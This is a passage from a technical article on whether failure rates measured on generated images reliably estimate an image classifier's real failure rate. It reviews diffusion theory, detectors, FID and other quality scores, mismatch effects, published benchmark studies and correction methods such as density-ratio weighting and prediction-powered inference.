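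The term with K arises because the generator starts from pure noise, while a real image still leaves a faint trace after time T. The term with h comes from moving in finite steps. Both shrink with a longer process and smaller steps. The last term depends on the network, whose learned score pushes the image in a slightly wrong direction at every moment. The squared errors add up to ε²T, and they contribute at most the square root of that sum to the total variation distance, up to a constant.

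The theorem covers real distributions with many separate clusters, which several earlier results excluded. But the network must be very accurate. If the constant is 1 and T is 9, ε must be below 0.0033 to keep the last term below 0.01. Near the end of the noising process, the score of a 32 × 32 color image has a length of about 55, so the network's error there could be at most about one part in 17,000.

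The theorem also fails if the real images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. The sampler adds noise in every direction and almost never lands exactly on the surface, so the total variation distance between generated and real images is 1. For this case, Chen, Chewi and colleagues stop the sampler slightly early and show that its output is close to real images with a little noise added. That guarantee would suit a classifier that adds the same noise to every photograph before labelling it. Any other classifier might fail at a different rate on clean photographs than on noisy ones.

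The theorem does not cover some common ways of running a diffusion model. It applies to a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, whereas DDIM is deterministic. *O(d/T) Convergence Theory for Diffusion Probabilistic Models under Minimal Assumptions* (2024) cites a counterexample for DDIM in which the score is accurate on average but the output is not close to the real distribution in total variation. Guidance replaces the learned score with a different one, so a small ε no longer implies that the output matches the real images.

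### Whether anyone can know the score error

The theorem takes ε as given. Chen, Chewi and colleagues write that guaranteeing a value for ε would require an understanding of neural network training that is "currently out of reach". *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (2023) raises the same problem with most of the literature. A bound that assumes a good score is less useful if nobody knows whether a finite sample is enough to learn the score.

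The training loss, averaged over real images outside the training set, equals ε² + V, where V is the loss of a perfect network. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* that V is above zero because different clean images can produce the same noisy image, so even a perfect network cannot always predict exactly what noise to remove. Nobody knows V for the real distribution, so ε cannot be calculated from the loss. Comparing the losses of two models on the same held-out images shows which has the smaller ε, but not how small it is.

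Xu and colleagues did find a way to calculate the lowest possible loss for a finite dataset. The loss measures how well a model fits that dataset, and they warn that a model that reached the minimum might be overfitting. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) reports that a generative model with zero training loss typically reproduces its training images, sometimes with small changes. A model that looks perfect by this measure may therefore be equivalent to the stored-image program.

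A model can learn the score well and still copy its training images. Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, constructed a case in which such a model can only output training images with Gaussian blur. This is compatible with the total variation theorem, because blurred copies of enough images can approximate a whole distribution, but the number of images needed grows exponentially with the dimension. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) argues that working diffusion models must succeed because something stops them from learning the exact score of their training set, such as a preference for smooth functions or the layout of the network. A useful guarantee for a deployed model would have to quantify that effect.

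Theorems that start from the number of training images have their own limit. *Minimax Optimality of Score-based Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that diffusion models can reach the classical best rate for estimating a density in total variation, and that no method can improve on it. For a density with smoothness s, this rate is n^(−s/(2s+d)), the same formula as for GANs with s in place of β. With s = 1, d = 20 and a million images, it is again 0.53. A theorem that assumes only smoothness therefore cannot guarantee a distance of 0.01 from a realistic training set. Real generators may do much better because photographs have more structure than smoothness alone, but then the proof has to assume that structure. *Improved Sample Complexity For Diffusion Model Training Without Empirical Risk Minimizer Access* (2025) does not assume that training reaches its optimum, but it makes other assumptions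 about the data and the network.

### What a detector can show

A tester can also compare the images directly, by training a detector to tell real images from generated ones, as Odunlami and colleagues did. Let A be the set of images that the detector calls real. Its balanced accuracy a is the average of its accuracy on real images, P(A), and its accuracy on generated images, 1 − Q(A):

a = ½ × [P(A) + 1 − Q(A)], so P(A) − Q(A) = 2a − 1

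The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions give to any one set of images. The images a detector labels as generated form one such set, so if the detector has accuracy a on equal numbers of real and generated images, the distance is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 90% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.8. If that accuracy was measured on 1,000 images of each kind, Hoeffding's inequality lowers the bound to about 0.745 at 95% confidence. The test images must be new to the detector, because it may have memorized the ones it trained on.

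An accuracy of 50% shows only that this detector found no difference. In the earlier example of the camera with even corner values, a detector that ignores the corner does no better than chance, although the TV distance is 1. The best possible detector classifies an image as real whenever its density is higher under P than under Q, and its accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. But a tester cannot know that a trained network is the best possible detector.

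A GAN's discriminator is also a detector, and successful training leaves it close to guessing. Chen, Liao and colleagues describe a 2017 result by Arora and colleagues about the differences that a discriminator network of limited size can find. About 1/ε² training images, up to factors that depend on the network, are enough to reduce these differences to ε. But the stored-image program would then pass as well, so two distributions can be close by this measure and far apart in total variation.

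Small distances are hard to detect even with the best detector. In the earlier table, claiming that the real failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 required a distance of no more than 0.0005. At that distance, the best detector is right 50.025% of the time. If the difference is spread evenly over all images, distinguishing this accuracy from guessing takes roughly ten million images, half of them real. A tester with 2,995 labelled real images and no failures could make the same claim about the failure rate directly. Differences concentrated in one kind of image are easier to find. If snow-covered signs make up 1% of real images, a sample of 300 real images will include at least one with 95% probability, and a person who knows that the generator never draws snow will notice it.

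### The objection about pixel traces

A detector may distinguish generated images from real ones by faint regularities in the pixels that the classifier ignores. It might then reach 99% accuracy, which puts the distance at 0.98 or more, even though P(F) and Q(F) are equal.

This objection weakens the evidence against a generator but isn't evidence in the generator's favor. Someone still has to show that the classifier ignores the traces, because adversarial attacks show that traces invisible to people can still affect a classifier.

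One check is to give the detector the classifier's scores for each image instead of the image itself. This removes any traces that don't affect the scores, so if the detector still succeeds, it has found a difference that does. That difference may be harmless, for example if the classifier is slightly more confident on generated images but right just as often. If the detector fails, a better one might still succeed. The scores also do not show which answers are wrong unless the correct labels are known.

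### Image-quality scores

Researchers usually rate generators with scores that rely on Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. The Inception Score uses only generated images. It is high when Inception assigns each image confidently to one class and the images as a whole cover many classes:

Inception Score = exp(average over generated images of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)))

where p(y|x) is the list of class probabilities for the image x, p(y) is the average of these lists, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A generator that produced just one convincing image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes could get the maximum score of 1,000. The formula contains no real images, so the score cannot limit the distance from them.

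The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does use real images. For each image it takes 2,048 numbers, called features, from an inner layer of Inception. It then compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features for real images (r) and generated images (g):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + trace(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Distributions with the same means and covariances have an FID of zero, however different they are otherwise. Suppose the FID is computed from only one feature, which follows a standard normal distribution for real images and is −1 or 1 with equal probability for generated images. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the FID is zero. A classifier that fails whenever the feature is between −0.5 and 0.5 would fail on 38% of real images but on no generated images.

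The FID also gives little weight to missing rare cases. If a generator leaves out the 1% of signs with snow on them, the mean of the features moves by 1% of the difference between the means for snowy signs and the others. The formula squares this shift, so the omission adds one ten-thousandth of the squared difference to the first term.

Precision and recall usually compare neighborhoods of Inception features. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to some real image, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to some generated one. Katz and colleagues measured recall with pixel distances instead. Recall can reveal missing kinds of images, but both measures can be perfect when the proportions are wrong, for example if rare signs appear a tenth as often in the generated set as in the real one. A classifier can also assign different labels to two neighboring images.

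These scores can disagree about the same model. Xu and colleagues list published results for DiT, a diffusion model of ImageNet photographs, with and without guidance:

| Measure | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 9.62 | 2.27 |
| Inception Score | 121.5 | 278.2 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.57 |

With guidance, the images scored much better on three of the measures, but the share of real images with a generated neighbor fell by ten percentage points. The lost images may well be the unusual ones on which a classifier fails. Xu and colleagues compared four ways of training on CIFAR-10 and also found a range of noise levels in which a worse fit to the data went with a better FID. They used this to design a training schedule that improves the FID. That is sensible if the aim is attractive images, but a tester who wants a failure rate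 has no reason to accept a worse fit for a better FID.

### Comparing predictions and correct labels

If each combination of predicted and correct label is equally common under P and Q, the failure rates are equal even if the distributions of images differ. With ten classes, there are only 100 combinations, and comparing their frequencies is far easier than comparing distributions over 3,072 pixel values.

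But filling in the table for real images requires their correct labels, and once the tester has those, the real failure rate is the share of images outside the diagonal. If the tester has 500 labelled real images and the classifier gets them all right, the exact limit on P(F) is 0.6%, without any generated images. Comparing this table with the one for generated images cannot prove that the mismatch error is much smaller, because the 500 real images are consistent with any real failure rate up to about 0.6%.

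With unlabelled real images, a tester can make only part of the comparison, by checking whether the classifier predicts each class as often on real images as on generated ones. A clear difference proves that the generated images don't match the real ones, although the failure rates may still be equal. Agreement proves very little, because classifiers with very different failure rates can predict each class equally often. For example, if there are two equally common classes, a classifier that is always right and one that is always wrong both predict each class half the time.

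### Real images that the generator has not seen

Comparisons with real images can also mislead if those images come from the generator's training set. A generator that reproduced its training images would get an FID of almost zero, and a detector could not tell the generated images from the real ones. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) examines this problem for data with a common and a rare class, such as surgical patients without a complication and those with one. Developers often generate extra examples of the rare class before training a classifier.

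A popular method, SMOTE, places each new example between two real ones from the rare class. The usual check is whether the real example nearest to the new one belongs to the rare class. That example is often one of the two used to make the new one, so the check succeeds automatically. This check passed 30, 14 and 19 of 91 such methods on three clinical datasets. When Hassanat and colleagues hid half of the real data from the generators and checked against that half, no method passed on any of the three datasets. However, real rare-class examples did about as badly on the stricter check, because the two classes overlap. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the usual check than about the quality of the generated examples.

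They also prove a more general result, using two possible populations that differ only in a region of probability ε. Every example in this region belongs to the rare class in one population and to the common class in the other. The generator draws all its examples from the region and labels them as rare, so its labels are all correct in the first population and all wrong in the second. The n training examples can be used to tell the two populations apart only if at least one falls in the region, which has probability at most nε. With 1,000 training examples and a region of probability 1 in 100,000, this is at most 1%. Generating more examples does not help, since they are the same in both cases.

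This is a worst case in which the generator ignores its training data. The experiments use tables of numbers with two classes, not images, but the proof does not depend on the type of data. The consequences are milder for failure rates than for the generated labels, because switching the correct labels in the region changes the real failure rate of a fixed classifier by at most ε. The argument therefore matters only for claims about very rare failures. Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, a preprint still in progress, argues more broadly that sampling from a generator does not supply the assumptions needed to apply a conclusion to real data.

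According to Hassanat and colleagues, telling the two populations apart takes about 1/ε real examples that the generator has not seen. For a region of probability 1 in 10,000, that is at least 10,000 labelled real examples. Testing the classifier on about 30,000 labelled real images without a failure would show directly, with 95% confidence, that its real failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

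## How mismatch changes the measured failure rate

A tester usually cannot prove that generated images match real ones closely enough. It still helps to know how a given mismatch would affect the measured failure rate, because some kinds make it too low and others too high. Unless otherwise stated, the calculations below use the running example's failure rate of 0.2% on generated images. Each calculation assumes that the generator differs from reality in only one respect.

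### Missing images and wrong proportions

The generator that never draws snow-covered signs is one case of a general rule. If a generator misses a share m of real images, the classifier fails on a share e of them, and everything else matches,

P(F) − Q(F) = m × (e − Q(F))

The measured failure rate is too low if the real images missing from the generator's output are harder to classify than the rest, and too high if they are easier. For example, if 1% of real images are missing and the classifier fails on 30% of those, a measured rate of 0.2% should have been about 0.5%. The missing images are more likely to be harder, because generators and classifiers often learn from similar collections of photographs, and both tend to do badly on whatever is rare there.

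Omissions from the generated images have the largest proportional effect on very low failure rates. If the generated images leave out 0.1% of real images and the classifier fails on all of those, a measured failure rate of 0.2% should have been about 0.3%, while a measured rate of 0.002% should have been about 0.102%, which is about fifty times as high.

A generator can also produce every kind of image in the wrong proportions. Let p and q be a group's shares of the real and generated images, and let e be the classifier's failure rate in that group. If the images within each group match,

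Q(F) − P(F) = sum over groups of (q − p) × e

A classifier might fail on 0.1% of daytime images and 1.1% of night images. If night scenes make up 10% of the generated images, the measured failure rate is 0.2%. If they make up 30% of the images the classifier sees in use, the real rate is 0.4%, and if they make up 2%, it is 0.12%. The proportions don't affect the failure rate if the classifier fails equally often in every group.

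Wrong proportions are easier to correct than missing images because the tester can reweight the failures, but reweighting corrects only the groups the tester thought of. For example, if the tester reweights day and night images but too few of the generated night images show rain, the night failure rate is still wrong.

### Images that are too easy or too hard

Even with the right mix of scenes, each generated image may be easier to classify than its real counterpart. In the sample images from *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, for example, newer text-to-image models tend to place the main object in the center, clearly visible, against a blurred or plain background.

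A mismatch between generated and real images can change a low failure rate by a larger factor than a high one. Suppose the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class follows a normal distribution, and the classifier fails when that lead is negative. A failure rate of 0.2% then means that the average lead is 2.88 standard deviations above zero. If the average lead is 0.3 standard deviations lower on real images, with the same spread, the real failure rate is 0.5%, or 2.5 times the measured rate. The same shift would raise a failure rate of 20% to 29%, or about 1.5 times the measured rate.

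Artifacts, which are defects that no camera produces, can instead make the measured failure rate too high. Suppose 1% of the generated signs have garbled lettering, and the classifier fails on 15% of those but on only 0.05% of the others. The measured rate is 0.2%, but the real rate is 0.05%. An overestimate like this can lead a developer to reject a good classifier or to spend weeks fixing failures that will never occur.

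Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose the generator with garbled lettering also produces no images like 1% of the real ones, and the classifier fails on 15% of that 1%. The measured and real failure rates are then both 0.2%. Fixing the lettering would make the images look better, but the measured rate would fall to 0.05% while the real rate stayed at 0.2%.

### Wrong labels and shared training images

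If 1% of the generated images have the wrong label, a perfect classifier has a measured failure rate of 1%. A classifier that really fails on 0.2% of images, and never agrees with a wrong label, has a measured rate of about 1.2%. In a test of 10,000 images, about 100 of its 120 apparent failures would be labelling errors. Such a test cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% unless someone checks the labels.

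Wrong labels can also hide failures. If another classifier assigned the labels, and the classifier under test makes the same mistakes, those mistakes count as correct answers. For example, if both classifiers give the same wrong answers on 1% of images and are right on the rest, the measured failure rate is zero, even though the real rate is 1%. Shared mistakes are most likely when the two classifiers were trained on the same photographs.

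A similar problem occurs when the generator learned from the classifier's training images. Suppose 60% of the generated images closely resemble those training images, and the classifier gets all of them right. The other 40% are like new photographs, on which it fails 0.5% of the time. The measured failure rate is 0.4 × 0.5% = 0.2%, below the 0.5% rate on new photographs.

### Classifiers trained on real images

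An experiment isolates the effect of testing on generated images only if the classifier was trained on real images. Otherwise, the classifier has adapted to the generator, and this adaptation affects its results on generated test images.

Li and colleagues compared the failure rates of 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers on real and generated images. They took the results for real images from RobustBench and ran AutoAttack on 500 StyleGAN2 images to get the results for generated ones. A classifier failed on an image if it gave the wrong label or if an attack of size 0.5 changed its answer. All 17 failed less often on the generated images, by 4.9 to 14.2 percentage points. Rebuffi_70_ddpm, for example, failed on 19.6% of the real images and 9.4% of the generated ones. With 500 images, chance accounts for three or four points either way, so most of the difference must have another cause.

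Shared training images may be part of the explanation, because both StyleGAN2 and the classifiers had trained on CIFAR-10. Three of the classifiers had also trained on extra photographs from outside CIFAR-10, and their average difference was 5.8 points, compared with 11.9 for the other 14. These three were also among the strongest classifiers, which left them less room to improve. But Rebuffi_70_ddpm was just as strong on real images as one of the three, and its difference was twice as large (10.2 points against 5.1). This comparison is also imperfect, because Rebuffi_70_ddpm had trained partly on images from a diffusion model, which may have made other generated images easier for it.

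On ImageNet, the difference was reversed for four of the five classifiers. They withstood attacks less often on images that Li and colleagues generated with a GAN called BigGAN than on real ones, by 5.7 to 9.2 points. The fifth did 1.4 points better on the generated images, which is within the range of chance. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, and a classifier may be counted as failing on an image that doesn't clearly show its assigned class. Li and colleagues accept that such ambiguity can occur but consider it outside the scope of their method. The results therefore don't show whether BigGAN's images were harder for the classifiers or more often mislabelled.

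*GenSyn10* found that generated images were harder for CIFAR-10 classifiers too. It tested 17 classifiers on 10,000 images from three text-to-image models: FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. All 17 were less accurate on these images than on real ones, by 1.8 to 9.1 percentage points, and their failure rates were 1.4 to 2.7 times as high.

Li and colleagues measured failures under attack, whereas *GenSyn10* measured ordinary mistakes, so the two results do not contradict each other. The generators also differed. StyleGAN2 had learned to imitate CIFAR-10, but the text-to-image models had not. Their images were reduced from 512 × 512 pixels to 32 × 32, and a fifth of the prompts described difficult images, such as those with the object partly hidden or slightly blurred by motion.

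Wrong labels probably explain little of the drop in *GenSyn10*. After further training on other images from the same three image generators, 16 of the 17 networks agreed with the assigned labels at least 98.5% of the time, and the best agreed 99.88% of the time. If the generators had drawn the wrong object at random in 3% of cases, no network could have agreed that often. A generator's consistent mistakes could still go undetected, because a network can learn to repeat them.

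The size of the drop depended strongly on the classifier. The seven networks with weights that *GenSyn10* calls native to CIFAR-10 lost 7.4 to 9.1 points. Seven of the eight networks first trained on ImageNet lost only 1.8 to 4.3 points. Even within the DenseNet family, DenseNet-169 lost 8.1 points and DenseNet-201 lost 1.9. A correction measured on one classifier may therefore be badly wrong for another.

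The gap between real and generated images also depends on the measure. In the chest CT study by Ibrahim and colleagues, accuracy was only 0.9 points lower on generated slices than on real ones, but precision, the share of COVID-19 diagnoses that were correct, was 2.6 points lower, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 3.5 points lower. The published precision and recall imply that the classifier missed about 0.65% of real COVID-19 slices and 1.5% of generated ones. False alarms rose more steeply, from about 0.3% of healthy real slices to 1.2% of healthy generated ones. The generated test would therefore mislead a hospital that cares mainly about false alarms more than the accuracy gap suggests.

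Some of the difference came from the cut-off, the probability above which the classifier reports COVID-19. The default is 0.5, but Ibrahim and colleagues tried a range of values. At the default, the MCC was 0.047 lower on generated slices than on real ones. At 0.24, which worked best on a separate set of real slices, it was 0.026 lower. Changing the cut-off changes which images the classifier gets wrong, so it changes the mismatch error even though the images stay the same. Ibrahim and colleagues advise against choosing the cut-off on generated slices, because that would hide part of the difference.

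*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison, covering 12 generated datasets, seven real ones and 24 networks. The networks decide whether two pictures show the same person, so the failure set contains pairs of pictures. The published averages include seven networks trained only on generated faces, so the comparison only partly isolates the effect of the test images.

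Accuracies on the two best generated datasets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, differed from those on real datasets by about three points on average. For MorphFace, the difference was 1.5 points against CALFW, which contains pairs of photographs taken at different ages, and 5.1 points against CPLFW, which varies the pose. A generated test can therefore estimate the real failure rate much more closely for some uses than for others.

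The differences were much larger under strict security settings. Borsukiewicz and colleagues set the cut-off so that only one in 1,000 pairs of different people would pass as the same person, and measured what share of same-person pairs the network rejected. This share differed from the share on real datasets by an average of 12 percentage points for MorphFace and 11 for Vec2Face. When the cut-off allowed no false matches, the average difference was 24 points for both.

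Sampling error probably accounts for some of this. Each generated test had only 3,000 pairs of different people, so about three pairs determined the first cut-off and one pair determined the second. IJB-B, one of the real datasets, uses about eight million comparisons and is much more likely to include two strangers who look almost identical. Under the strictest setting, the generated datasets differed from IJB-B by more than 55 points.

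### Classifiers trained on generated images

*GenSyn10* also measured the same networks before and after further training on generated images, which shows how much a classifier's training affects the mismatch error. The table gives failure rates for five of these networks.

| Network | Real images, before | Generated images, before | Real images, after | Generated images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
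| ResNet-50 | 6.34% | 15.27% | 47.98% | 1.27% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 2.28% | 5.30% | 16.16% | 0.19% |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 1.72% | 3.60% | 26.37% | 0.19% |
| Swin-Base | 1.17% | 3.14% | 5.50% | 0.21% |
| ViT-Base/16 | 5.03% | 7.23% | 4.88% | 0.15% |

The generated test overstated ResNet-50's failure rate by 8.9 points before the extra training and understated it by 46.7 points afterwards. Only the classifier changed between the two measurements, not the real or generated distribution.

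Three of these networks closely match the running example. After the extra training, EfficientNetV2-S and ConvNeXtV2-Base each failed on 19 of 10,000 generated images, and Swin-Base failed on 21. The exact 95% limit on the generator failure rate is about 0.3% for all three, but their real failure rates were 16.2%, 26.4% and 5.5% respectively. The first two differed by ten points despite having the same test result.

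These networks had started from real images, but *When Pretty Isn't Useful* trained a ResNet-50 on generated images alone, using 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes and the class name as the prompt. With Qwen-Image as the generator, the classifier labelled 97.9% of new generated images correctly, but only 9.9% of real photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on real images labelled 73.0% of the photographs correctly.

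When generated images make a poor training set, the cause is more likely to be a lack of variety than wrong labels. Classifiers trained on real photographs classified the generated images comparatively well, so wrong labels are unlikely to be the main problem. Generators whose images covered only a small part of the range of real photographs often produced poor training sets. A classifier can learn to separate the classes within that part without learning what distinguishes them elsewhere.

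Many image generators work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Artifacts from this step had only a small effect. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* trained classifiers on real photographs that had been compressed and decoded in this way, which lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 73.0% to about 70%. Classifiers trained on images from the best of the thirteen generators reached only 45.5%, so most of the loss must have come from something else.

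Odunlami and colleagues tried to remove differences in content. They took 10,400 photographs from eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears, and had a vision-language model describe each one. They then used the descriptions as prompts for the generators FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. The first three recreated every photograph, but HunyuanImage recreated only 1,000 because it was so expensive to run. Together they generated 32,200 images.

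A detector trained to tell the generated images from the photographs separated them almost perfectly, although many of the generated images look photorealistic to people. The detector was based on V-JEPA, a network that had not trained on ImageNet and so could not simply recognize the photographs. The total variation distance between the two distributions must therefore be close to 1, even though the descriptions match. But the detector may have relied on the kind of pixel traces, discussed earlier, that a classifier ignores.

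The deliberately bad classifier described earlier had an error of at most 0.5% on generated images and up to 99.25% on real ones. If one classifier has both error rates, the total variation distance is at least 98.75%, and any cap on the density ratio must be at least 0.9925/0.005, or about 199. A distance or ratio this large makes the corresponding bound useless for these generators. If the generated images had covered the real ones well, no network could have learned both the correct labels on the generated training images and the wrong labels on the real ones, because the labels would have conflicted.

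Mismatch can also harm ordinary training. In a simulation with points in a plane, Odunlami and colleagues trained networks on generated points and gradually moved those points away from the real ones, across the boundary between the two classes. At one distance, the best runs classified real points as accurately as any classifier could, while the worst did no better than guessing. Moving the points along the boundary reduced accuracy less on average, because both classes stayed in the training set, but results still varied widely between runs.

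### Why a correct ranking can come with a wrong rate

Developers often need to know only which classifier is better. For two classifiers with failure sets F₁ and F₂,

Q(F₁) − Q(F₂) = [P(F₁) − P(F₂)] + [mismatch error of the first − mismatch error of the second]

If the mismatch error is the same for two classifiers, it cancels out when their failure rates are compared. For example, 1% wrong labels turn failure rates of 0.1% and 0.3% into about 1.1% and 1.3%. Both rates are far too high, but their order and the difference between them are still right. If the generated images are easier and halve every classifier's failure rate, the order is still right, but the difference is half as large as it should be.

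In *GenSyn10*, the three best original classifiers on real images were also the three best on generated images, in the same order, and the rank correlation across all 17 was about 0.95. But the classifiers' failure rates on generated images were up to 2.7 times as high as on real images. The generated face datasets MorphFace and Vec2Face show the same pattern. At the cut-off that wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people as matches, their average rank correlations with the real datasets were 0.88 and 0.90, even though the rates differed by more than ten percentage points.

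Ibrahim and colleagues ranked subgroups of patients instead of classifiers. For the seven subgroups they could evaluate, the ranking on generated slices was identical to the ranking on the large real reference set, both for MCC and for the share of COVID-19 slices detected. For MCC, the ranking on a small real test set had a correlation of only 0.61 with the reference ranking. The values of these metrics on generated slices were less reliable than the rankings, as the earlier comparison by subgroup size showed. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend using generated slices to find the subgroups that need attention, and real slices, where there are enough, to measure performance on them. They leave open whether rankings of different classifiers on generated slices would also be correct.

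The ranking of classifiers can be wrong if the mismatch affects some more than others. In the example with night scenes, the first classifier fails on 0.1% of daytime images and 1.1% of night images. Suppose a second one fails on 0.2% and 0.5%. If 10% of the generated images show night scenes, the first classifier looks better, with a failure rate of 0.20% against 0.23%. If 30% of real images are night scenes, the second is better, with 0.29% against 0.40%.

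In Li and colleagues' study, the classifiers ranked differently on real and generated images. For the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.73. The classifier that ranked second on real images ranked eleventh on generated ones, and the one that ranked eleventh on real images ranked fourth on generated ones. On ImageNet the correlation was 0.6, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only five classifiers.

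Some generated face datasets ranked the networks much less accurately. ControlFace10k, which its developers designed for evaluation, had an average rank correlation of −0.52 with the real datasets, so it tended to rank weaker networks higher. A low FID did not guarantee an accurate ranking. CemiFace had a lower FID than MorphFace or Vec2Face but an average rank correlation of only 0.65, compared with 0.87 for the other two. Borsukiewicz and colleagues chose the best two of the 12 datasets using the same 24 networks they report results for, so those two datasets' correlations may be somewhat lower for new networks.

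Comparing classifiers trained on different generators is even riskier. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* tested each classifier on new images from the generator it was trained on. Across the 13 generators, the rank correlation between accuracy on generated images and accuracy on real ones was about −0.77. The classifier with the highest accuracy on generated images was the second worst on real photographs. When a generator's images vary little, new ones are easy to classify, but a classifier trained on them learns little about real images.

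Odunlami and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between 90 networks' error rates on generated and real images when the generator stayed the same. The networks belonged to 14 families, with randomly chosen depths, widths and other settings. The relationship was close to linear for each generator, and the fit was closest for Qwen-Image.

Even with such a correlation, the real failure rates could be several times the measured ones. A developer could correct for this by fitting a line relating the two, but would need real images to do so.

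Even with the right line, individual classifiers can lie some distance from it. With the highest squared correlation, 0.92, the typical distance is √0.08, or 28%, of the standard deviation of the real error rates. If that standard deviation were ten percentage points across the 90 networks, a typical network would be 2.8 points from the line. We could still tell a poor network from a good one, but 2.8 points is 14 times the failure rate in the running example.

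Correlations also tend to be higher when the classifiers differ widely in quality. In *GenSyn10*, the rank correlation is 0.95 across networks with real accuracies from 82% to 99%. It is only about 0.5 for the seven networks with native CIFAR-10 weights, whose real accuracies are between 92.8% and 94.1%. Sampling error explains some of this drop, since several of these networks differ by less than chance alone could produce. But developers often have to choose between classifiers of similar quality, and the overall correlation overstates how much a generated test would help them.

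A correlation describes the classifiers in the sample and does not bound the error of any other classifier. A line fitted to the 90 ordinary networks would have suggested that the deliberately bad classifier was one of the best on real images, but it misclassified almost all of them. The 90 networks probably followed the line because they were trained with ordinary methods and processed images in similar ways, so a classifier built or trained differently may not follow it.

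## Guarantees that combine generated and real images

Suppose a tester has 500 labelled real images as well as 10,000 generated ones. The simplest way to use both is to pool them and count the failures. On average, the pooled failure rate is

(500 × P(F) + 10,000 × Q(F)) / 10,500

This still contains 95% of the mismatch error, because 95% of the images are generated. Abdel-Azim and colleagues warn that treating generated data as real in this way can bias the result and make the inference invalid. Other methods use the real images to correct the generated failure rate or to limit the influence of the generated images.

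### Weighting the generated failures

A tester who knew the density ratio r of every generated image could correct the failure rate by weighting. An image-label pair is r times as likely under P as under Q, so each generated failure should count r times. With N generated images,

estimate of P(F) = (1/N) Σᵢ r(xᵢ, yᵢ) × 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

The earlier classifier fails on 0.1% of daytime images and 1.1% of night images. If 10% of the generated images and 30% of the real ones show night scenes, r is 3 for night images and 0.78 for daytime images. A test of 10,000 generated images will typically have 11 failures on night images and 9 on daytime images. The weighted estimate is (11 × 3 + 9 × 0.78) / 10,000, or 0.4%, which is the failure rate on real images.

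Weighting works only if Q covers P. If the generator never produces snow-covered signs, the sum contains no snowy failures. The other signs have a ratio of 0.99, so the estimate averages 0.99 × 0.2%, or about 0.2%, while the real rate is 0.7%. If the ratios are exactly right, their average over the generated images is also 0.99, which shows that the generator misses 1% of real images. But testers often rescale estimated weights to average 1, which hides the missing 1%.

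Nobody knows the densities of real photographs, so the tester has to estimate the ratios. One way is to train a detector on equal numbers of real and generated images. If the detector assigns an image probability c of being real, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). When c is close to 1, small errors in c cause large errors in the ratio. For example, a probability of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99, and 0.999 gives 999.

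The error in the weighted failure rate is the average over Q of (estimated ratio − true ratio) × 1[failure], so it depends only on the ratios for images where the classifier fails. In the running example, there are 20 such images among 10,000. If the detector's ratios for those 20 are half their true values, the estimated failure rate is also half what it should be, even if the other 9,980 ratios are correct.

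An excellent detector causes a different problem, because it can push the weighted failure rate close to zero for any classifier. The detector that Odunlami and colleagues trained separated real and generated images almost perfectly, which means the two sets barely overlap, so it would give nearly every generated image a ratio close to zero.

Even with exact ratios, large weights make the estimate noisy. If failures are unrelated to the weights, N weighted images provide about as much information as N/S unweighted ones, where S is the second moment of the ratio. In the earlier example where the generator's pixel noise was 5% too strong, S was about 600,000, so a million generated images would provide less information than two unweighted ones. Weighting by a few known groups, such as day and night, avoids such extreme weights, but then the generated images within each group have to match the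 real ones.

### Correcting predictions with labelled images

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that needs no density ratios. It uses a small set of labelled real images and a large set of unlabelled ones from the same distribution. Let Y be 1 if the classifier fails on an image and 0 otherwise, and let g be a guess at Y that doesn't use the correct label. With n labelled and N unlabelled images, the estimate is

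average of g over the unlabelled images + average of (Y − g) over the labelled images

If g is too low on average, the first term is too low and the second makes up the difference. The expected value is therefore P(F), however bad the guesses are. The variance is

Var(g)/N + Var(Y − g)/n

With many unlabelled images, the first part is negligible. If Y − g varies less than Y, the estimate then has a smaller variance than the failure rate on the labelled images alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

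*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to five ImageNet classifiers, using each classifier's confidence in an answer as the guess at whether it was correct. The resulting estimates were about as precise as 50% more labelled images would have given without the guesses. All the images were real, and only the guessed labels were synthetic.

Generated images cannot simply take the place of the unlabelled real ones. The first term would then average g over Q while the correction still averaged it over P, so the expected value would be

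P(F) + (average of g under Q − average of g under P)

The bracket is a mismatch error for g, and more generated images would not reduce it.

### Pairing real and generated images

The correction works for generated images if each is made from a real one. Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to text in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, prompting a language model with one real text at a time and asking for a new one. They did this because synthetic samples not made from real ones offer no statistical guarantee unless the model matches reality perfectly. For images, a tester could use the procedure of Odunlami and colleagues, in which one model describes a photograph and another generates an image from the description.

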